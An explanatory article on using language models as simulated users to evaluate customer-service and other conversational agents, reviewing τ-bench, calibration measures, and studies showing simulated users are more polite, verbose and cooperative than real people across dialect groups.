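# Language Models as Simulated Users in AI Evaluation, and Whom They Fail to Represent

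## What is a simulated user, and why do evaluations use one?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the human side of a conversation with an AI system under test. Researchers and companies use simulated users to evaluate assistants that work over many messages, such as those that change flight bookings or handle returns for a shop. A fixed list of questions cannot test such an assistant, because what a customer types next depends on the assistant's last reply. Recruiting people to play the customer is slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, call this use of language models a dominant paradigm.

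The agent is the assistant under test. It talks with the user and may also act through tools, for example by changing records in an order database. The user model is the language model that plays the simulated user, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. An agent's score depends on both the agent and the user model. In a robustness check from *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work alongside simulated people, a GPT-4.1 agent solved between 16 and 24 of the same 60 tasks, depending on which of four user models it was paired with. Chance may explain part of this eight-task difference, but the score is still hard to interpret without the name of the user model.

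Evaluators run these tests to learn how an agent would perform with real people. The method is popular, but it is still unclear whether the results predict this, and for which people. Simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real customers, and a study with participants in four countries found that simulated users match some groups of English speakers less closely than others.

### A τ-bench conversation, step by step

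The best-documented example is τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for "tool-agent-user"), a test of AI customer-service agents released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail tasks are set in an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders.

In one retail task, the user model plays a customer who wants to exchange a skateboard, following an instruction that the agent never sees. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) prints a lightly adapted version of the instruction, without the customer's name. "User i49" lives in zip code 32286 and wants a shorter skateboard made of bamboo. If there are several, the customer wants to hear every option with its price and will take the most expensive, assuming that price means quality. The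 customer also wants to exchange a garden hose for the type in another order that is still pending. Scripts in the later τ²-bench have separate fields for the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer does not know, and how to behave, such as being mysterious and revealing little (*Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, 2026).

The agent instead starts with the shop's policy and fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. In the adapted version, the user model opens by giving an email address. The policy requires the agent to identify every customer first, so it calls a tool that finds the matching account. The user model then makes its request, and may bring up the skateboard and the hose together or one at a time. To answer, the agent has to call tools that return the customer's orders and the full list of skateboards, with prices and stock. It lists the shorter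 bamboo boards, and the user model should pick the most expensive. For the hose, the agent must open the pending order, see which type it contains and find the matching item number.

Before changing anything, the agent must describe the exchange in detail and wait for an explicit yes. It then calls the exchange tool with the order number, the old and new item numbers and a payment method. The user model sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so its only information about what happened comes from those messages. When it has no more requests, it sends a stop marker to end the conversation.

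A short program then computes the score from an answer key:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct database, and 0 otherwise; $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, and 0 otherwise. For example, another retail customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. Under the answer key, the agent earns a 1 only if it makes exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle with the refund going to her credit card, and its messages include the strings "54.04" and "41.64". A wrong item number or a missing amount gives a 0.

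This scoring is quick and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, but it can miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could return the bottle without asking for the confirmation the policy requires and still score 1. The scoring also needs a correct answer key. Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks on its τ-bench *Benchmark* page after removing those with faulty keys or unclear descriptions.

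The user model's messages can affect the outcome as much as the agent's actions. Yao and colleagues include a failed conversation in which the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows one exchange per order. The user model mentioned "a couple of exchanges" but described only the keyboard, so the agent exchanged it and could no longer exchange the thermostat. A customer who had described both items in one message would probably have been able to exchange both. In another failure, Mei Kovacs wants a less bright desk lamp. The agent offered a dimmer lamp and one exactly as bright as the old one, and the user model chose the second.

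Yao and colleagues count both cases as failures of the agent. That is fair, since the agent had the exchange rule in its instructions and should never have offered the wrong lamp. But the same agent would have succeeded at the lamp task with a more careful shopper. The researchers checked 50 failed airline conversations by hand for each of four ways of running the user model, and found that it caused only 2 to 4 percent of the failures. That count covers the user model's own mistakes, such as invented facts, and doesn't measure whether a real customer would have typed the same things.

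### Playing the user and rating the agent

In τ-bench, the user model only talks to the agent. Some evaluations also have it rate the agent afterwards. Zhou and colleagues treat talking and rating as separate roles, and they added a survey to τ-bench with questions on efficiency, human-likeness and willingness to use the agent again, among others. A model can do well at one role and badly at the other. Of the sixteen user models in their main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku matched people's ratings most closely but their communication style least closely, scoring 78 and 22 on scales where 100 is a perfect match.

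A judge model, by contrast, grades a finished text or conversation without taking part in it. A test can use both a simulated user and a judge. One example is *Tau2*, a version of τ²-bench in Inspect Evals, a collection that the UK government maintains. In its airline tasks, one model plays the customer and a grading model later checks whether the agent met goals written in plain language.

Simulated users are easy to confuse with simulated survey respondents, another use of language models. A simulated respondent answers a questionnaire in place of a member of the public, and its answers usually don't change the later questions. A simulated user talks to an agent whose next message depends on the user's last one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a simulated user as a kind of "text world model", a function that takes the state of the conversation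 and the agent's latest action and returns the user's reply. One unrealistic reply early on can change the rest of the conversation, so a language model might reproduce a population's average opinions quite well and still be a poor substitute for its members at a shop's help desk.

### Cost, speed and repetition

With GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the user model, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per retail task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user. Seshadri and colleagues used human users instead and expected each to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. Running all 115 retail tasks eight times takes 920 conversations. At those rates, the simulated users would cost about $210, while human users would need roughly 130 to 150 hours, not counting recruitment time. Simulated conversations can also run at the same time, but according to Inspect Evals, a single run of the airline tasks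 can consume about 60 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill.

Repetition is the harder thing to get from people. Someone who did the skateboard task yesterday knows how it goes today, whereas a user model starts afresh from the same instruction every time. Yao and colleagues used this to measure how consistent an agent is. Their metric, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

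$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. When Seshadri and colleagues ran the skateboard task five times with GPT-4o on both sides, the agent succeeded three times. That gives 0.6 for one attempt, 3/10 for two in a row and 1/10 for three. Across the retail tasks, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o fell from about 61 percent on one attempt to under 25 percent on eight.

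The agent chose its most likely words while the user model varied its wording at random, so much of the variation between attempts came from the simulated customer. This is a good test of whether an agent copes with rephrasing, but eight runs of one user model may differ much less than eight real customers would.

Simulated users are older than large language models. Early versions in the 1990s reproduced statistical patterns in user behaviour, according to *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025). The best-known rule-based design, the agenda-based simulator of 2007, turns a goal into a stack of pending moves, such as naming a product, giving its material and asking the price. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that it updates the stack after each reply from the system, then takes the next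 move that its designers' rules allow. Such simulators were cheap and repeatable, but their language varied little, and *MUSE* (2026) notes that writing rules for each new domain took a lot of labour. Researchers next trained neural networks on recorded dialogues, which they first had to collect. A language model needs neither hand-written rules nor recorded dialogues. Most recent work prompts an ordinary assistant model to act as a user, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), but developers trained that model to be a good assistant rather than a believable user.

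### Where simulated users are in use

Sierra followed τ-bench with τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. The latest version adds spoken conversations and tasks that require searching large collections of company documents. Sierra calls the original the de facto standard for researchers, model builders and enterprises. Sierra is describing its own product, but the UK government's collection supports the general point, since as of June 2026 it includes τ²-bench tasks in retail, airline, telecom and banking. It lists GPT-5 scores of 82.5 percent in retail, 58 percent in airline and 93.9 percent in telecom, with GPT-4.1 as the user model. In telecom and banking, the simulated customer has its own tools, so it can act on the environment as well as talk.

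Evaluations also use simulated users outside customer service. *HAS-Bench* includes bargaining, research and coding, and Zhou and colleagues cite simulated users in software engineering and clinical diagnosis. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) covers how developers can test their own products with simulated users before release.

The other large use of simulated users is training. In reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error, and a simulated user can supply as many trials as the developer can pay for. Li and colleagues describe a system called Simia in which one language model plays the user, the agent and the environment, producing more than 90,000 artificial steps of training data from a handful of examples. If developers train an agent on simulated users and then test it on similar ones, a habit that works on simulated users but annoys people could go unnoticed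 in both training and testing. Yet *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and human users in interactive settings as scarce.

### Which English speakers

Those comparisons involve groups of people whose usual labels are easy to mix up. A person's L1 is their first language, and an L2 is one they learned later. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that American schools and publishers treat as the norm. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect that many Black Americans grow up speaking, and it has its own regular grammar. Its speakers are native speakers of English. "Non-standard" means only that a dialect differs from the norm, not that it is faulty.

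Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian English are established varieties too, each with its own vocabulary and conventions. Some of their speakers grew up with English, and others learned it after Hindi, Swahili, Yoruba or another language. So "non-US", "non-native" and "non-standard dialect" are three different categories. An AAVE speaker from Chicago is American and a native speaker. A Nigerian who grew up speaking English in Lagos is also a native speaker, but not American. A Texan who learned English after Spanish is an L2 speaker in the United States, and may well write SAE. Any of these people may belong to an underrepresented population, a group whose language or behaviour is scarce in a model's training data or in the human samples researchers use to check simulators.

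Seshadri and colleagues provide most of the evidence on these varieties. They asked Americans to describe their everyday English and kept White participants who answered "mostly" SAE and Black participants who answered "mostly" AAVE, leaving out anyone who reported a mixture. Race and dialect therefore vary together in their data, so a gap between the two groups may not be due to dialect alone. Participants also reported their own dialect, and someone who uses AAVE at home may type something close to SAE to a shop's chatbot. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, participants described themselves as at least proficient in English, but Seshadri and colleagues do not report their first languages, so the results for those countries cannot be read as results about L2 speakers.

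## What must a simulated user get right to stand in for people?

Whether a simulated user is good enough depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Suppose a shop has two candidate agents and only wants to know which is better. Simulated customers who are too easy to please can still give the right answer, as long as they are equally lenient with both agents. But if the shop used them to estimate how many real shoppers will get their refund, the estimate would be too high.

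*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a point psychologists have long made about tests of people. It quotes a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The 2025 paper's example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is fairly good evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

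Salaudeen and colleagues also distinguish a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. The share of real customers whose exchange goes through is a criterion, and helpfulness is a construct. Success with simulated customers is a different criterion, so someone has to show that it predicts success with real ones. A claim about helpfulness also needs an argument that completing exchanges is what makes an assistant helpful. Developers sometimes skip these steps. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Anthropic presented τ-bench scores as a measure of "agentic tool use" in 2024, although the customers in that test were simulated.

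### Four claims, roughly from easier to harder

Evaluators use simulated conversations to support at least four kinds of claims: that one agent performs better than another, that an agent succeeds with 70 percent of its users, that it serves one group worse than another, and that a particular person would react in a particular way.

Simulated users can produce success rates that are far off and still rank two agents correctly, if the error is similar for both. If agent A succeeds with 60 percent of people and agent B with 50 percent, and simulated users add 15 points to both, A still leads by 10 points. There is some evidence that rankings are reliable in practice. *GAUGE* (2026) reports that an evaluation with simulated users and a model judge ranked 25 agents much as an automatic check of their results did, with a correlation of 0.94. However, the satisfaction scores from the same evaluation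 were unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. Agreement with an automatic check also doesn't show that real users would rank the agents this way.

The ranking becomes unreliable if the error differs between the agents. Running both against the same simulated user doesn't prevent this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing attacks on AI systems, argues that using the same procedure on both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such an error by telling simulated users to favour one agent, excuse its mistakes and accept imperfect work from it. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing methods for checking simulators detected it.

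Simulated people can also produce a difference where real people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments with language models as participants. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant with people. The experiments did not involve conversations with an agent, so the figures are a reason for caution about tests like τ-bench but can't be used to estimate how often the same error occurs there.

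An error that raises every agent's score equally doesn't affect their ranking, but it does affect a claim that one agent succeeds with 70 percent of users. If simulated users add 15 points to every score, a true success rate of 60 percent would be measured as 75 percent. When an agent's score changes with the model simulating the user, as it did in *HAS-Bench*, the different scores can't all be correct for the same customers.

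To show that the agent serves one group worse than another, an evaluator has to estimate the difference between the groups correctly. This is in one way easier than estimating how well the agent serves each group, because an error that affects both groups equally cancels out. But the simulated users must differ between the groups as real people do, and the evaluator needs enough real people from each group to check this.

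Claims about an individual are usually the hardest to support, since a simulator can resemble a population without resembling any of its members. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues cut simulated conversations short, which gave users less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections. This raised some scores for similarity to the real population, because the uncut simulated users had been writing more messages than real ones. People are also not fully predictable. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations of about 1,000 people, built from in-depth interviews, that were 85 percent as accurate at reproducing survey answers as the people themselves were two weeks later. The result is impressive, but it concerns a questionnaire, and few evaluators have a long interview with each customer.

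### Behaviour, outcomes and decisions

Behavioural fidelity is how closely simulated users' messages and conversational moves match those of people. Outcome calibration is how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matches its success rate with people. Decision fidelity, a term from *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), is whether simulated users accept, hesitate, refuse and leave as real users do when they face real choices. A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another.

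Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well calibrated as a simulated user but behaved unrealistically. In the comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, it scored 26.4 out of 100 for communication style, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 against one another. Its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between the groups of people. This is possible because τ-bench does not score how natural a user sounds, and a courteous paragraph can lead to the same database change as a three-word fragment if both contain the right order number.

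GPT-5.1 had roughly the opposite profile. It reacted much as people did when things went wrong, scoring 88.1 against their 93.5, but its calibration error was 0.172, about twice that of people. It is a weaker example because it scored only 47.3 for style. None of the 31 user models matched people in every aspect of behaviour, so the study can't show whether a simulator that did would also be well calibrated.

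Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found a similar split when they tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent. One simulator best reproduced the ranking of agents, and a different one best reproduced users' behaviour. They also planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. The behavioural index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none of them, and the best existing method detected six. Their own new method detected all ten, but they designed it with the gaps in the older methods in mind.

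Decision fidelity requires a different kind of data. In τ-bench, the instruction tells the customer what to want, and Chen points out that this is also true of paid participants who play the customer. A participant told to exchange a skateboard never has to decide whether the exchange is worth the trouble. Even if a simulator matched these participants in both behaviour and outcomes, the match would not show how it handles a real choice.

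Simulated customers can match the real purchase rate while getting every individual decision wrong. This would happen if 50 of 100 real customers bought something and only the simulated counterparts of the other 50 did. Chen therefore requires simulated users to match real ones among buyers and non-buyers separately. A simulated customer can also have good decision fidelity but poor behavioural fidelity, for example by giving up at the same point as the real customer but with a gracious farewell where the real one typed "busy". That might be enough for testing whether an agent pushes customers too hard, but not for testing whether it understands curt messages.

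### The paired probe

If a real and a simulated conversation end differently, it is hard to say why. The simulated user may have behaved differently from the real one, or the agent may have given a different reply early on that changed the rest of the conversation. The paired probe avoids this problem by starting both users from the same point in the conversation.

Chen applied it to sales conversations with real customers whose eventual purchases were on record. The probe works as follows:

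1. Choose a message that the real customer wrote, about 30, 60 or 90 percent of the way through the customer's side of the conversation.
2. Give the user model the real conversation up to that message, along with a profile of the customer, and ask it for the next message only.
3. Have the same judge model assign both messages, the real one and the simulated one, to a stage on the way to a purchase: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
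4. Subtract the real stage from the simulated one.

In one case the real customer wrote "No need", which the judge labelled as resisting, while the simulated customer wrote "Tell me about it", which it labelled as engaging. The difference is 2 − 0 = +2, so the simulated customer was two stages too interested. Chen averages these differences within each conversation and then compares the averages for customers who later bought and customers who didn't:

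$$\Delta = \bar{D}_{\text{non-buyers}} - \bar{D}_{\text{buyers}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average difference for a group. If Δ is positive, the simulator exaggerates non-buyers' interest more than buyers' interest.

Some of the judge's mistakes cancel out. If it rates every message that follows a price quote half a stage too high, the error affects the real and simulated messages equally. But real customers write more tersely, so if the judge scores short messages as hostile, it will make them look more resistant than they are. Chen repeated the scoring on a subset with a judge from a different model family and found a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a quirk of one judge, but labels from human readers would be better evidence.

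The probe also has limits as a test of complete conversations. The evaluator returns to the real transcript after each simulated message, so small errors can't build up. Late in the conversation, the user model has read many messages from the person it is imitating, which probably makes its task easier than in τ-bench. And because each probe needs a message from the real customer, it can't directly test when a customer would leave without replying.

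### Calculating the calibration error

For outcome calibration, Seshadri and colleagues adapted the expected calibration error (ECE), a standard measure of whether a classifier is right as often as its stated confidence implies:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

The two $s_i$ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users on tasks of difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. If the two rates are equal at every level, the ECE is 0.

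Take two levels with equally many conversations. With simulated users, the agent succeeds on 40 percent of the hard tasks and 80 percent of the easy ones. With people, it succeeds on 60 percent of each. Both averages are 60 percent, so the simulator looks perfect. But the ECE is

$$0.5 \times |60 - 40| + 0.5 \times |60 - 80| = 20 \text{ percentage points}$$

An evaluator who trusted the simulated results would misjudge both the hard and the easy tasks, expecting far more trouble with the hard ones.

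The ECE ignores the direction of errors. If people had succeeded on 20 percent of the hard tasks and 60 percent of the easy ones, the ECE would again be 20 points, but the simulator would now be too optimistic at both levels. Errors on individual tasks can also cancel within a level, as they did between levels in the plain average.

Chance also pushes the ECE upwards. Most groups in the study by Seshadri and colleagues had about 40 participants, each doing four tasks, which gives roughly 27 conversations at each of six levels. If the true success rate were 50 percent at every level and the simulated rate matched it exactly, the observed human rates would still differ from it by about 8 points on average. With 22 participants, the size of the smallest group, the average difference would be about 10 points. So even a perfect simulation can have an ECE of 8, and a smaller group can have a higher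 ECE even if the simulation predicts it equally well.

Another problem is that Seshadri and colleagues use the same five simulated runs to sort tasks by difficulty and to measure the simulated success rate. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, which puts the task at the 0 percent level. If the agent repeated those tasks with the same simulator, it would probably succeed in some runs. Chance in the sorting could therefore explain some of the apparent error on the hardest and easiest tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by basing difficulty on the average over all their simulators.

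### Equal error across groups

A simulator can have a small average error and still be misleading about groups. For a comparison between groups X and Y, its errors need to be similar in both size and direction. If $h$ is the agent's success rate with people in a group, $s$ the rate with simulated users and $e = s - h$ the error, then

$$s_X - s_Y = (h_X - h_Y) + (e_X - e_Y)$$

The simulated gap is the real gap plus the difference between the two errors. Some invented success rates, in percent, show what can happen:

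| Case | X: people | X: simulated | Y: people | Y: simulated | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal errors | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden disparity | 65 | 65 | 50 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| Created disparity | 60 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

Evaluators should expect a hidden disparity by default. Standard τ-bench runs use one set of simulated customers for everybody, so they can't show a gap between speakers of different dialects, however large the real one is. If an agent misreads certain AAVE phrasings, a simulated customer who writes only SAE will never expose the problem. Once evaluators simulate each group separately, they can also create a disparity, for example if the user model plays one group as more confused than its members really are.

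A simulation can have the same ECE for two groups and still hide a disparity between them. Suppose an agent succeeds with 70 percent of group X and 50 percent of group Y, but the simulated rate is 60 percent for both. The error is 10 points for each group, but the simulated rate is too low for X and too high for Y, so the 20-point disparity disappears. Evaluators therefore need to know the direction of the error for each group as well as its size.

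Some errors are shared across groups. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) found that part of the models' error on opinion surveys was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between two countries. But a correction can shift error from one group to another. When Chen told the user model it could lose interest, the average error nearly vanished, but simulated versions of the eventual buyers became too reluctant.

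How well an agent serves a group is separate from how accurately a simulator predicts the agent's success with that group, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent succeeds with 60 percent of group X and 75 percent of group Y, and the simulated rate is 60 percent for both. Group Y gets better service, but the simulator underestimates its success rate by 15 percentage points. A better simulator would correct this error in the test, but customers would get better service only if the agent improved.

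Seshadri and colleagues report that AAVE speakers had lower success rates and larger calibration errors than SAE speakers. These findings are not independent, because the study compares both groups with the same simulated success rates. Wherever the human rate is already below the simulated rate, any further drop increases the calibration error by the same amount, so part of AAVE speakers' larger error may simply reflect their lower success rate.

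## How do simulated users behave differently from people?

Simulated users write longer and more polite messages than people, reveal more information at once, and are more patient with the agent. Researchers have found these differences in customer service, web search and everyday chatbot use. The differences are large enough to make an agent look better than it is, though how much better depends on the model simulating the user.

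### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Participants read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, typed a stop command when they were done and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, giving 495 conversations. The researchers then ran 31 user models on the same tasks with the same agent.

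They summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100 with six equally weighted parts. Four parts concern behaviour: communication style, how users give out information, how they handle uncertainty and ask questions, and how they react to errors. The other two are outcome calibration and agreement with people's ratings of the agent. For each behaviour, the match between the simulated rate $M$ and the human rate $H$ is

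$$\text{match} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

The match is 100 if the rates are equal, and it approaches 0 as one becomes many times larger than the other. Applied to some of GPT-4o's habits, the formula gives:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
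| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The researchers counted most of these with word lists, so a message containing "please" counts as polite even if the customer is furious. A separate model trained to recognise formal writing gave a similar result, classing 70 percent of one simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52 percent of people's.

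When Zhou and colleagues compared the three groups of people with one another, the average index was 92.7. The best user model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst scored 46.9. DeepSeek-V3.1 differed most from people in communication style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. The index is less sensitive to errors in the success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo had a calibration error of 34 percentage points but still scored 66 out of 100 on that part.

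One retail task illustrates the style gap. The customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three messages and the participant in eight. In an airline task where the agent kept finding the wrong booking, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking the agent had found. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such exchanges are.

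The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose user models. The highest rate was 77.8 percent, but a typical user model inflates success by less. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the simulated users' cooperativeness, which they say puts the agent in "easy mode". This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying cooperativeness on its own.

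A simulator that makes the agent fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. The study included four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or to sound human, and all four gave success rates below 63.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the task instructions. One of them was UserLM-8B, from *Flipping the Dialogue*. In that paper's test, GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent on maths and coding tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8B did. No people did the same tasks, so it is unclear which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with real users.

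Simulated users also rate the agent too generously. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey for the same conversations that people had rated. On a three-point scale for how human-like the agent seemed, its average rating was 1.11 points higher than theirs, more than half the length of the scale. Its average was also 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

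τ-bench's automatic score didn't agree well with the participants either. They considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that scored 1. Some of this is to be expected, since participants had no answer key and could miss a wrong item number. A correct refusal can also earn a 1 and still leave the customer without what they came for.

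English was the main language of 89 percent of the participants, and 66 percent were White, so the study can't show whether simulators imitate other groups less accurately. Seshadri and colleagues examined that question in four countries. All the participants talked to the same agent. The researchers repeated the simulations with a Gemini agent and five user models, and the ranking of the user models stayed much the same, but they did not recruit people to talk to the second agent. Their measure of reactions to errors counts frustrated or accusatory words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

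### Conversations that people started themselves

People who open a chatbot because they need something may write differently from participants in a study. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore began with 1,000 real English conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs, covering 16 subjects from cybersecurity to songwriting. A language model summarised what each user had wanted, such as a résumé for an accounts assistant, and seven simulators then pursued the same goals with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback to the assistant, emotion, readability and vocabulary, personal details, knowledge, and language errors.

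Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, compared with 418 for GPT-4o-mini and 659 for GPT-5.2 when the models' only persona was "a human user". The simulated users praised the assistant far more often, expressed more joy and said more about their relationships, past and plans. About 45 percent of GPT-4o-mini's feedback labels would have to change to match real users' mix of feedback, compared with about 28 percent for GPT-5.2.

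The simulators were unrealistic in different ways. According to an automatic grammar checker, GPT-5.2 made errors about as often as people did, while GPT-4o-mini made less than a quarter as many. Some differences between simulated and real users would change what a test measures. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly asked the assistant to write or edit something, whereas GPT-4o-mini often asked for advice on how to do it. An assistant that gives good advice but writes poor cover letters would therefore do better in a test with simulated applicants than in one with real applicants.

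UserLM-8B was closer to real users on most dimensions, but it had an advantage because its training data came from one of the two collections. It still misjudged when to end a conversation. The study provides little evidence about users who give up early, because it included only real conversations with at least four user messages and didn't let most simulators stop sooner. Liu and colleagues also relied on a language model for much of the labelling, and they warn that the logs may not reflect how people use chatbots now.

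Newer models behave similarly. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, measured how much of a task users had explained by the end of their first message. Real chatbot users had explained 56 percent, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, simulating users, had explained between 70 and 77 percent. Tests with simulated users may therefore miss that an agent is bad at asking questions, because the simulated user gives the information before the agent needs to ask.

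In conversational search, *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. But the same simulator agreed with NIST, the US standards institute, on which search results were relevant, so a model can apparently judge search results well even if it imitates searchers poorly.

### Customers who can walk away

Chen's objection to assigned goals applies to the participants recruited by Zhou and colleagues, who never truly decided whether to leave. A judge model also removed conversations in which participants hadn't made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions, which probably made early exits even rarer. If real customers give up more readily than these participants did, the agent would succeed with fewer than 63.6 percent of them, and the simulators would be even less accurate.

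The objection doesn't apply to the chatbot logs, because those users had their own reasons for using the chatbots. But those logs don't record a decision with consequences. Chen had 2,790 Chinese-language conversations that did, between a matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Of these parents, 793 paid.

Chen applied the paired probe at 1,109 points in 374 of these conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers. Claude played the parent, using a profile with details such as occupation and the child's age. On the five-stage scale from resisting to deciding, the simulated messages were on average 0.09 stages closer to deciding than the real ones for buyers, and 0.40 stages closer for non-buyers. At one point, for example, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?" Non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1 percent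 of real messages but 13.5 percent of simulated ones, and were considering the purchase in 21.9 percent of real messages but 40.1 percent of simulated ones.

The simulator did not produce false purchases. Both real and simulated non-buyers were at the deciding stage in 4.3 percent of messages. For buyers, however, only the averages matched closely. The share of messages at the considering stage was 33.7 percent for real buyers and 46.6 percent for simulated ones. The difference between buyers and non-buyers was about the same size when Chen used a DeepSeek model to play the parent.

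Chen concludes that the failure is concentrated among non-buyers, but even a perfect simulator would show some difference between the two groups. Suppose that at the same point in a conversation, half of the parents write "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and later pay. If the simulator is given only the conversation so far, it has no information about which kind of parent it is playing. A perfect simulator would therefore write "busy" half the time for both groups, making it seem more interested than the real non-buyers and less interested than the real buyers.

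This can't be the only problem, because the errors would then cancel out over all customers. Claude was too interested on average for both groups, by about 0.3 stages when weighted by the actual shares of buyers and non-buyers. So Chen's data are good evidence that simulated customers are too interested, but weaker evidence that they are especially bad at imitating customers who leave.

The excess interest could lead a developer who relied on simulated customers to think that sales pitches work much better than they do. After a pitch, real customers were considering the purchase in 45.3 percent of their replies, and simulated customers in 75.2 percent. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 percent for real customers and 4.7 percent for simulated ones.

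These figures come from a single service, in a setting where people often refuse indirectly, but similar gaps may exist in ordinary assistance. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that when an assistant challenged users, real users changed how often they disputed its replies far more than one GPT simulator did. Other user models came closer to real users.

### Is assistant training to blame?

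A common explanation is that simulated users are more patient and informative than many real users because developers trained the underlying models to be good assistants. A base model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including arguments, half-finished questions and rude replies. Developers then train it to give helpful, complete and polite answers. Chen also favours this explanation but did not test it.

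The most direct test is to compare the same model before and after assistant training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven pairs of models, each of which wrote the next human message in English conversations. The messages were scored on their similarity to human-written ones, where 1 means the two collections of text are indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit posts and two sets of chatbot logs, and their assistant versions scored clearly lower. The base models' messages were also more varied.

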